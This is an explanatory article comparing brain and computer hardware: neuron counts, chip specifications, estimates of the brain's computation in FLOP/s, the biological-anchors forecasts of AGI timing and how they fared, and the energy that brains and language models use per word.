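# Brain hardware and computer hardware: what the differences imply for the speed and efficiency of artificial general intelligence

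## Neurons, chips and the question in dispute

The human brain is the only undisputed example of a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, so people forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do) often compare computer hardware with it. Some facts favour the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and others favour the machine. A nerve cell can signal at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip goes through more than a billion cycles in that time. Some writers conclude that machines will match people only slowly and at great cost, others that machines will far surpass people, and others that the comparison settles very little.

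### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith (2020) describes how neurons work in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries signals away from the cell body. Pumps in the cell membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, protein pores called ion channels open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, the spike, travels down the axon.

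The axon ends at synapses, its contact points with other cells. An arriving spike lets calcium in, which can trigger the release of a chemical. The chemical drifts across a thin gap and opens ion channels in the receiving neuron, slightly raising or lowering its voltage. The synaptic weight summarises the size of this voltage change. Weights change with the activity of the two cells, and neuroscientists consider these changes in weight a main basis of learning. One spike passing through one synapse counts as one synaptic operation, the usual unit for comparing brains with chips.

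Some neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells, and some connect through direct electrical junctions. The brain's non-neuronal cells, about as numerous as its neurons, may do some of the information processing. Nobody knows how much of this a machine would need to copy, which is one reason why estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude.

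The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a count on adult male brains, cited by Carlsmith, that found 86.1 ± 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024) reexamined the statistics in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and argued that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. This hardly matters for a comparison with chips, since other quantities are uncertain by a factor of ten. About 16 billion of the neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and planning. Nobody has counted the synapses, so researchers multiply the number of neurons by an average of one thousand to ten thousand synapses per neuron, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

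Neurons spike rarely: *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* roughly estimates, from the brain's power supply, an average of about one spike per second per neuron. If a spike lasts about a millisecond, a typical neuron is silent 99.9% of the time. The estimate is indirect, and the rodent data in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* give averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, so it could be off by a factor of a few. Some neurons can reach nearly 1,000 spikes per second, but they cannot sustain that rate. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* estimates that a single spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and treats this energy use as a severe limit on how much a population of neurons can fire.

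### Transistors, accelerators and models

A transistor is a switch that uses one electrical signal to control another. Engineers combine transistors into circuits that store bits and do arithmetic, and a clock, a regular electrical pulse, keeps the circuits synchronized. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does many multiplications at once for AI. Engineers usually measure its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.

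A current example is the MI455X, which the chip maker AMD launched on 23 July 2026. It has 320 billion transistors and a peak clock rate of 2.4 billion cycles per second. AMD rates it at about 40 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with very coarse four-bit numbers and at 5 × 10¹⁵ with sixteen-bit ones. The main memory is separate from the arithmetic circuits and consists of twelve stacks of memory chips that together hold 432 gigabytes. The processor can read or write 23.3 terabytes of stored data per second, a rate called the memory bandwidth.

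An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights (the name echoes the synaptic weight), and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. During training, the system runs repeatedly on examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is on average a little shorter than an English word. NVIDIA explains that the speed of this phase is limited by how fast weights move from memory to the arithmetic circuits, not by how fast those circuits can calculate.

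Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many.

### The parts side by side

| | Human brain | 2026 accelerator (AMD MI455X) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | about 86 billion neurons; 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 320 billion transistors |
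| Switching or firing rate | about 1 spike per second on average; peaks near 1,000 | up to 2.4 billion clock cycles per second |
| Signal speed | up to about 100 m/s in the fastest axons, around 1 m/s in thin ones | of the order of 10⁷ m/s in wires on a chip; about 2 × 10⁸ m/s in optical fibre between chips |
| Power | about 20 W | probably about 2,000 W |
| Size | about 1.4 kg and 1,350 cm³ | a package a few centimetres across, plus cooling and power supply |

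The brain's weight, volume and power of 15 to 25 watts come from *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. The chip's power is the least certain number in the table because AMD has not published it. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates somewhat more than 2 kilowatts from the consumption of the rack that houses the chip; the previous model drew up to 1,400 watts. NVIDIA's plans for its comparable Rubin GPUs imply a similar figure, since 40,000 of them on a 100-megawatt site comes to 2.5 kilowatts each, including a share of everything else on the site. The Rubin has two pieces of silicon of around 800 mm² each, a size that HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) describes as the limit of what factories can make.

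So one accelerator uses roughly a hundred times the power of a brain. The other rows do not compare like with like. The MI455X has almost four times as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, while a circuit that multiplies two numbers takes hundreds of transistors or more. A transistor is more like a single ion channel. If we count synapses instead of neurons, the brain has at least 300 times as many as the chip has transistors.

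The speed comparison also depends on which firing rate is used. The chip's clock is about two million times faster than a neuron's peak rate and about two billion times faster than its average rate. The peak rate matters for how quickly a brain can respond, and the average rate for how much work it does in total and how much energy that takes. Quoting the larger ratio as the machine's advantage in thinking speed would therefore be a mistake. Each clock cycle also only gives a transistor the opportunity to switch, and most transistors do not switch in most cycles.

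### What natural selection favoured

These figures for the brain are a product of natural selection, which favoured animals that left more descendants on the food they could find. Better thinking counted only as far as it helped with that. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the brain makes up 2% of human body weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest (65% in newborns). Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their calories, and they may have to forage for up to eight hours a day. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking made the larger human brain possible, because it releases more calories from the same food. Fire came into use around 1.5 million years ago, about when brains began to grow past 40 billion neurons, which fits her explanation, though nobody can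 test it directly.

Food was one of several constraints on the brain. Anthropologists have suggested that in an animal that walks upright, the birth canal limits the size of the infant's head. Wiring also limits brain size, because in larger brains axons take up a growing share of the volume and signals have farther to travel. Primates partly escaped this limit because most of their cortical neurons stay small as the brain grows. If a rodent had 86 billion neurons and its brain followed the usual rodent pattern, that brain would weigh 45 kilograms. The blood must also carry away the brain's heat. *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* reports that the amount of sodium neurons have to pump back out, which accounts for a large part of the energy used in spiking, is lowest at about 37°C.

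Materials are perhaps the largest difference between brains and engineered hardware. A brain has to grow from a single cell, out of proteins, fats and salt water, and keep working for decades while it grows and maintains itself, which ruled out copper wire. Evolution also could not start over with a new design, as a chip company can, because every change had to work within a framework some 600 million years old.

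Under such constraints, an organ can be excellent by one measure and poor by another, sometimes for the same reason. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use but makes the signal only about 40% faster. Where calories were scarce, the energy saved by thin axons was often worth the loss of speed. The brain is thus slow partly because it saves energy, and engineers with access to far more power need not make the same trade-off.

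### Hardware, organisation and algorithm

Arguments about brains and computers often fail to separate hardware, organisation and algorithm. Hardware means the physical parts, with their speed and energy use. Organisation is how the parts fit together, such as whether memory is located with the arithmetic units or apart from them, and whether a unit works at every clock tick or waits for a signal. The algorithm is the procedure the parts carry out, including learning. One of these can often be changed without changing the others. For example, the same trained model gives practically the same answers on an AMD chip, an NVIDIA chip or an old laptop with enough storage, but the running time and electricity bill differ.

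*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, shows how easily the three merge. It compares the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a frontier language model with the brain's 20 watts and attributes the gap to architecture, though little of what it describes concerns transistors themselves. Part of it is organisation, since present chips keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between the two takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Part is algorithm, since the typical language model it describes multiplies through billions of weights at every step whatever the input, while only a small fraction of the brain's neurons spike at any moment. The paper also remarks that a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, which reflects the learning procedure and whatever evolution had already built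 into the child.

The two headline figures also can't be compared directly, because one is an amount of energy and the other is a rate of using it. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. The training run still uses about 14,000 times as much, but it produces a model that its owner can copy at will rather than a single adult.

Of the three, scientists know least about the brain's algorithm. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Zador and colleagues, who now have a full map of the fruit fly's brain, still hold that a wiring diagram does not yield behaviour by itself. Carlsmith also describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard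 methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, they found interesting patterns but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information. If that failure carries over to brains, better recordings alone will not reveal the algorithm.

### Three conclusions that people draw

Some people infer from the brain's low power consumption that machines will struggle to come anywhere near it. They can point to signs that neurons are close to as good as neurons can get. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would be useless, because the accidental opening of a single ion channel could set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the cortex are not far above that limit. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have also evolved much the same basic circuits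 for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests a mature design. The dispute is over whether a limit on protein channels in salt water has any bearing on silicon. The Landauer limit, the least heat that must accompany the erasure of one bit, does apply to both, but how far each system is above it is a separate question. Zador and colleagues treat the brain's efficiency as a target. They hope that within ten to twenty years a machine will match today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt.

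Other people argue from the brain's slowness that machines could think much faster. If a system went through the same steps as a human mind a million times faster, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Judging by components alone, the table makes such a speedup look possible. It does not show that one clock cycle can do the work of one step in the brain, or that the machine could fetch its data fast enough. Even a mind that fast might spend much of its time waiting for experiments or for other people.

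On a more deflationary view, the hardware comparison is weak evidence in either direction because the outcome depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith, whose report estimates how much computation would suffice to match the brain, warns that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way or that of present AI systems. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made well-known forecasts of when computers would equal the brain in raw power, granted that enough hardware achieves nothing without the right software, and offered further arguments about where the software would come from. But hardware and algorithms are not fully independent, at least in machine learning. Training, as Carlsmith observes, turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so the amount of hardware available also affects which algorithms people find.

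## How much computation the brain performs

Anyone who forecasts AGI from hardware needs an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Moravec and Kurzweil needed one to predict when computers would match the brain's raw computing power. These estimates are usually expressed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so forecasters have to convert spikes and synapses into FLOP/s, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

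Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. In a summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is a steel one. A builder who works out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel might learn that 100,000 are enough, but not the smallest sufficient number, which could be far lower. There is also no clear number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge, which is why Carlsmith avoids speaking of the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s.

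Such a figure covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and that data reach the arithmetic circuits fast enough to keep them busy, so a chip's FLOP/s rating alone is not enough to determine whether it could do a brain's work. The figure also covers only running a trained system, and excludes the much larger amount of computation needed to train it.

### Counting spikes

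Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. The chemistry inside a neuron affects the rest of the brain only through the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry. Such a model would use most of its computation to handle the spikes that arrive at synapses, and Carlsmith estimates the amount by multiplying three numbers.

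| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per synaptic operation | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One FLOP per synaptic operation is enough for the simplest model, in which each arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to a running total in the receiving neuron. The high value allows a hundred times as much computation, in case synapses are more complicated. Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. With about 10¹¹ neurons, this again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so it at most doubles the total. A million FLOP/s would be enough to model the currents through a neuron's ion channels, which is more detail than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

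He assumes that the computation needed for learning falls within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow compared with spikes, but he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. He adds nothing to the estimate for the brain's other signals, such as neuromodulators and the activity of non-neuronal cells. These may well matter to how the brain works, but each is slower than spiking, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly relevant to the task, so he doubts that they would add much to the total.

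Errors in the firing rate matter little. The rodent averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second mentioned earlier exceed Carlsmith's high value, but they would raise the top of the range by a factor of four at most, and the range already spans a factor of ten thousand. The choice of what to count matters more. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) used a deep neural network, the kind of many-layered model behind current AI, to imitate a single neuron closely, and Carlsmith notes that doing this for the whole brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

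Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and many of them do overlapping work, so modelling each one may be wasteful. The same kind of counting can also overestimate the FLOP/s capacity of human-made computers, whose actual capacity is known. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger overall, but grants that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

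### Scaling up from the visual system

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. The classic example is Moravec's calculation for the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye that first processes an image and sends the result to the brain along about a million axons. Moravec, a roboticist with experience of computer vision, took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do it with 10⁹ calculations per second.

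Carlsmith finds that the brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's estimate for the retina, 10⁹ calculations per second, by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. Moravec's own figure for the brain in his 1988 book *Mind Children* was 10¹³, which corresponds to a factor of 10⁴.

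The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different lighting and signalling that something expected has failed to appear. Deep neural networks that predict the retina's output cover more of these functions, and Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a full retina. This is at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, and the same scaling factors give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. The networks may well use more computation than necessary, since nobody designed them to minimise it. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it may be a poor guide to the rest.

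Carlsmith applies the same approach to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching human recognition would take a hundred times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the brain, which implies 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls two of the inputs "very made-up", so the overlap with the mechanistic range is weak confirmation.

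### Energy and communication as checks

Carlsmith's limit method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, so it could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased one bit. The maximum would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased eight bits, and about 10¹⁹ with today's multiplier circuits. None of these figures is a strict upper bound on what a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain may not work through operations that resemble FLOPs. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the real requirement is far lower than these figures, mostly for reasons that do not depend on the Landauer limit.

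The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move around. It assumes that a sensible design would not pair a lot of arithmetic with too little communication. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity is no better than that of a V100, an NVIDIA GPU that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, used a standard test of how many links in a network a computer can follow per second. The group counted each synaptic operation as following one link and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a brain with the same ratio. The two results differ by at least a factor of 100, and Carlsmith did not vet either.

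Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are judgements, because no formula combines the methods. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and found no consensus. He warns that his way of choosing them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. The estimates also each span several orders of magnitude, and ranges that wide will often overlap whether or not they are right.

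### One gaming computer

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, started from the mechanistic method and reached a lower figure. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10¹⁵, which implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. He allows one FLOP per operation, for a total of at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He argues that even this is far too high, because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons, whereas an engineer who understood the brain's learning procedure could program it directly.

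Byrnes illustrates this by imagining a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. It would work, but it would take orders of magnitude longer than having the laptop multiply them directly. He later added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less exact but fully playable imitations had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes suggests that running the brain's procedure directly may take 100 times less computation than simulating its hardware, though he says he is giving that number without justification.

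Byrnes therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He gave a 75% probability that one PC with this card would be enough to run, at human speed, an AGI that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The forecast assumes a few years of work on efficiency after people have learned how to build such a system. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people were much less optimistic, with a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that they were imagining larger versions of today's methods. His greatest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will compensate by using much more computation.

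Jacob Cannell, who had criticised a draft of the post, accepted about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second but denied that a GPU rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could perform them. A GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, tables of numbers in which it processes every entry, including the zeros. In the brain, each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, and most neurons are silent at any moment. Cannell estimated that representing such a sparse network as dense matrices would take at least 10¹⁵ entries, nine-tenths of them zeros for connections that do not exist, and that processing them all about a hundred times a second would require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expected moving data between memory and processor to be a further obstacle.

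The objection is sound for a copy of the brain's circuit, but Byrnes does not aim to make one. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of what a dense network can do. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3, as in a training step, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it handles language and related concepts, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, then a thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much. Cannell put the GPT-3 figure nearer 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and called it roughly equal to the figure for a thought, within the uncertainty. On either estimate, the dense network avoids the thousandfold increase in computation that a dense copy of the brain would require. How much this proves depends on whether one pass through GPT-3 is worth as much as a human thought, which neither of them had a way to measure.

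### Against a 2026 chip

AMD rates the MI455X, the accelerator described earlier, at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with sixteen-bit numbers. Dividing each estimate by this figure gives the number of chips needed to match it in arithmetic alone.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | MI455X chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 0.0002 to 0.2 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 0.2 |
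| Mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.002 to 20 |
| Cannell's dense copy of the brain | 10¹⁷ | 20 |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 2 to 20,000 |
| Energy ceiling, eight bits per FLOP | 10²¹ | 200,000 |

One chip thus has five times the arithmetic that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and twenty chips would cover the top of his mechanistic range. According to a passage by Cannell that Byrnes quotes, GPUs could already do up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second around 2022. If Carlsmith's figure is right and arithmetic was the only obstacle, a single GPU could have run an AGI since about then. Nobody has done this, perhaps because the software is missing, the memory is too small, or the estimate is too low, and comparing FLOP/s cannot show which explanation is correct.

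### From a brain figure to a date

Carlsmith's report was part of a larger forecasting effort at Open Philanthropy, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis in a 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", on when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec, she asked when developers could afford to train such a system. One input is a brain-based estimate of the computation needed to run it. Multiplying that estimate by the amount of experience the system has to work through gives the FLOP needed for training. The total depends greatly on whether the system must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

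Cotra took a weighted average over several biological quantities. The largest was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, whereas training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. She then projected how fast the gap would close as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and algorithms became more efficient. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

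Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. Moravec had expected supercomputers to reach his 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. The supercomputers arrived on time, in 2008, but human-level AI did not. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge, and that only the first can be forecast by extending a trend.

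He also thinks the resources one kind of system needs can't be inferred from what another kind uses. A brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody infers that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see the absurdity, he says, because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, so the same inference about computation looks reasonable. He is confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. Neurons can take only about a hundred sequential steps in the time it takes to perceive something, so the brain has to do in parallel much that a fast processor could do sequentially with fewer operations.

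Chess gives some support for this. In 2018 Christiano remarked that playing chess far better than any human takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes did a rough check and found the claim plausible, since a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million adjustable weights, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. But chess is a narrow task, and Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain, though he did not know how much better.

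The comparison with 20 watts does not settle the matter, because a computer that reproduced all the relevant signalling in a brain would do what the brain does, whereas supplying a machine with 20 watts does not guarantee that it will. If the estimate of the computation needed for such a copy is right, it is an upper bound on the computation needed to run an AGI. This bound is not enough to predict when AGI will be built, because people still have to find the software.

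Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that Cotra's forecast should serve as a bound on when AGI will arrive, first in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and then, against Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Cotra had estimated the cost of a brute-force route, training a very large model by known methods. Karnofsky reasoned that by the time anyone can afford that route, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one, so her dates should if anything be too late. Yudkowsky replied that this argument works only if the brute-force route leads to AGI, which he doubted. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender for reaching AGI.

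### What went wrong

Events have supported Karnofsky on this point. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that performance has mostly kept improving predictably with scale and that no new paradigm has replaced the neural networks of 2020. The largest change he sees came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. But he considers Cotra's median of the early 2050s no longer plausible, because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

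Alexander attributes most of the error to one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress. His figures come from John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, built by Tom Davidson in 2023. Crox used data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. They expected effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

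Cotra had written that she spent less time on this parameter than on any of the other main ones. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

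With Epoch's numbers in place of the old ones, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches other current forecasts, but the model has not yet been tested against the actual arrival of AGI. If AGI does arrive around 2030, whether the original forecast failed will depend on how it is read. As a soft upper bound, a date in the 2050s would be correct but not very useful. Cotra, however, recommended reading her dates as a rough central estimate, and on that reading they would be about twenty years too late.

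The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s matters surprisingly little to the forecast. Alexander reports that the model's dates barely change if one discards all the other anchors and keeps only the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days. This is because when effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, a hundredfold error in the brain's FLOP/s moves the date by about two years. As long as growth continues at that pace, the difference between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s shifts the forecast by only a few years.

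To connect the brain figure to actual AI systems, Cotra also had to guess how much less efficient the machine learning of 2020 was than the brain, and settled on about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph points out that this guess was based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, along with the energy efficiency of a V100. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of algorithms in 2020, and would have produced much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

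## Energy use and the physical limits of computation

A single 2026 accelerator draws about a hundred times as much power as a human brain. Efficiency also depends on how much work each does per second, so the difference in power doesn't make the accelerator a hundred times less efficient. Forecasters have argued over how the efficiency of the two compares today and how much more efficient physics allows machines to become. If machines can still become much more efficient, AI would have room to improve very quickly once it reached human level.

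### Energy per word

One way to measure the brain's efficiency is by the energy it uses per spoken word. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, starts from the median speed of conversation, about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 20 × 60 = 1,200 joules a minute, or 1,200 ÷ 200 = 6 joules per word at that speed. Someone who speaks at 100 words a minute uses 12 joules per word, and at 300 words a minute the figure is 4.

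Olin-Ammentorp used public energy measurements of twelve language models running on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs. He doubled the energy per token to get the energy per word, assuming two tokens to a word. This overstates the models' energy use, since a token is usually only a little shorter than a word, but they still used clearly less energy per word than people do.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from tests of 46 models in 1,858 configurations on the same two kinds of GPU. Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation when one B200 GPU handled up to 512 conversations at once. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure. The measurements cover only the GPUs, and accelerators use 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, so the total energy could be twice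 as high. A larger model with 235 billion weights needed about 0.4 joules per token on harder questions.

Models that reason at length before answering use much more energy per reply. Averaged over the models tested, a conversational reply took 184 joules, while an answer to a graduate-level science question, with about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, took 4,625 joules. That would run a brain for just under four minutes, and most people would need longer to answer such a question. However, the study did not measure how many of the answers were right.

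The machine can also lose this comparison. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, divide the energy needed to write N tokens into a fixed part and a part that grows with each token:

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

The fixed part of the energy use includes reading the prompt. In one test, a small model with one billion weights processed sixteen requests at a time, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. It used 0.72 joules per token for replies of 512 tokens and 7.46 joules per token for replies of 10 tokens. At two tokens per word, the short replies took about 15 joules per word, more than twice what a human speaker uses.

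Most of that energy went into the fixed part, which was roughly 70 joules per request. A person listening to the same prompt at 200 words a minute would take ten minutes and use 12,000 joules. The figure of 6 joules per word covers only speaking, so a comparison that includes the energy the machine uses to read but not the energy the person uses to listen overstates the machine's relative energy use.

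Energy comparisons with the brain also favour the machine if they assume that it serves many users at once. It uses little energy per word only in that case, because it can then fetch its weights from memory once for all of them. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches of requests cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A robot working alone would not get this saving, whereas a brain is efficient with a single stream of thought.

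The brain's 20 watts also power seeing, hearing and regulating the body. Olin-Ammentorp includes all of this energy because a person cannot switch these functions off. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, note that the brain's energy use varies little across different activities. The brain would therefore use nearly all of the 6 joules even if the person were not talking.

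The models are also much smaller than a brain. The brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses as Qwen 3 32B has weights, and the model can't do everything a human speaker can. If AGI requires a far larger model, each word will take more energy, though perhaps not in proportion to the model's size. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a set of power measurements on H100 GPUs, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights used only 7.3 times as much energy per token as one with one billion.

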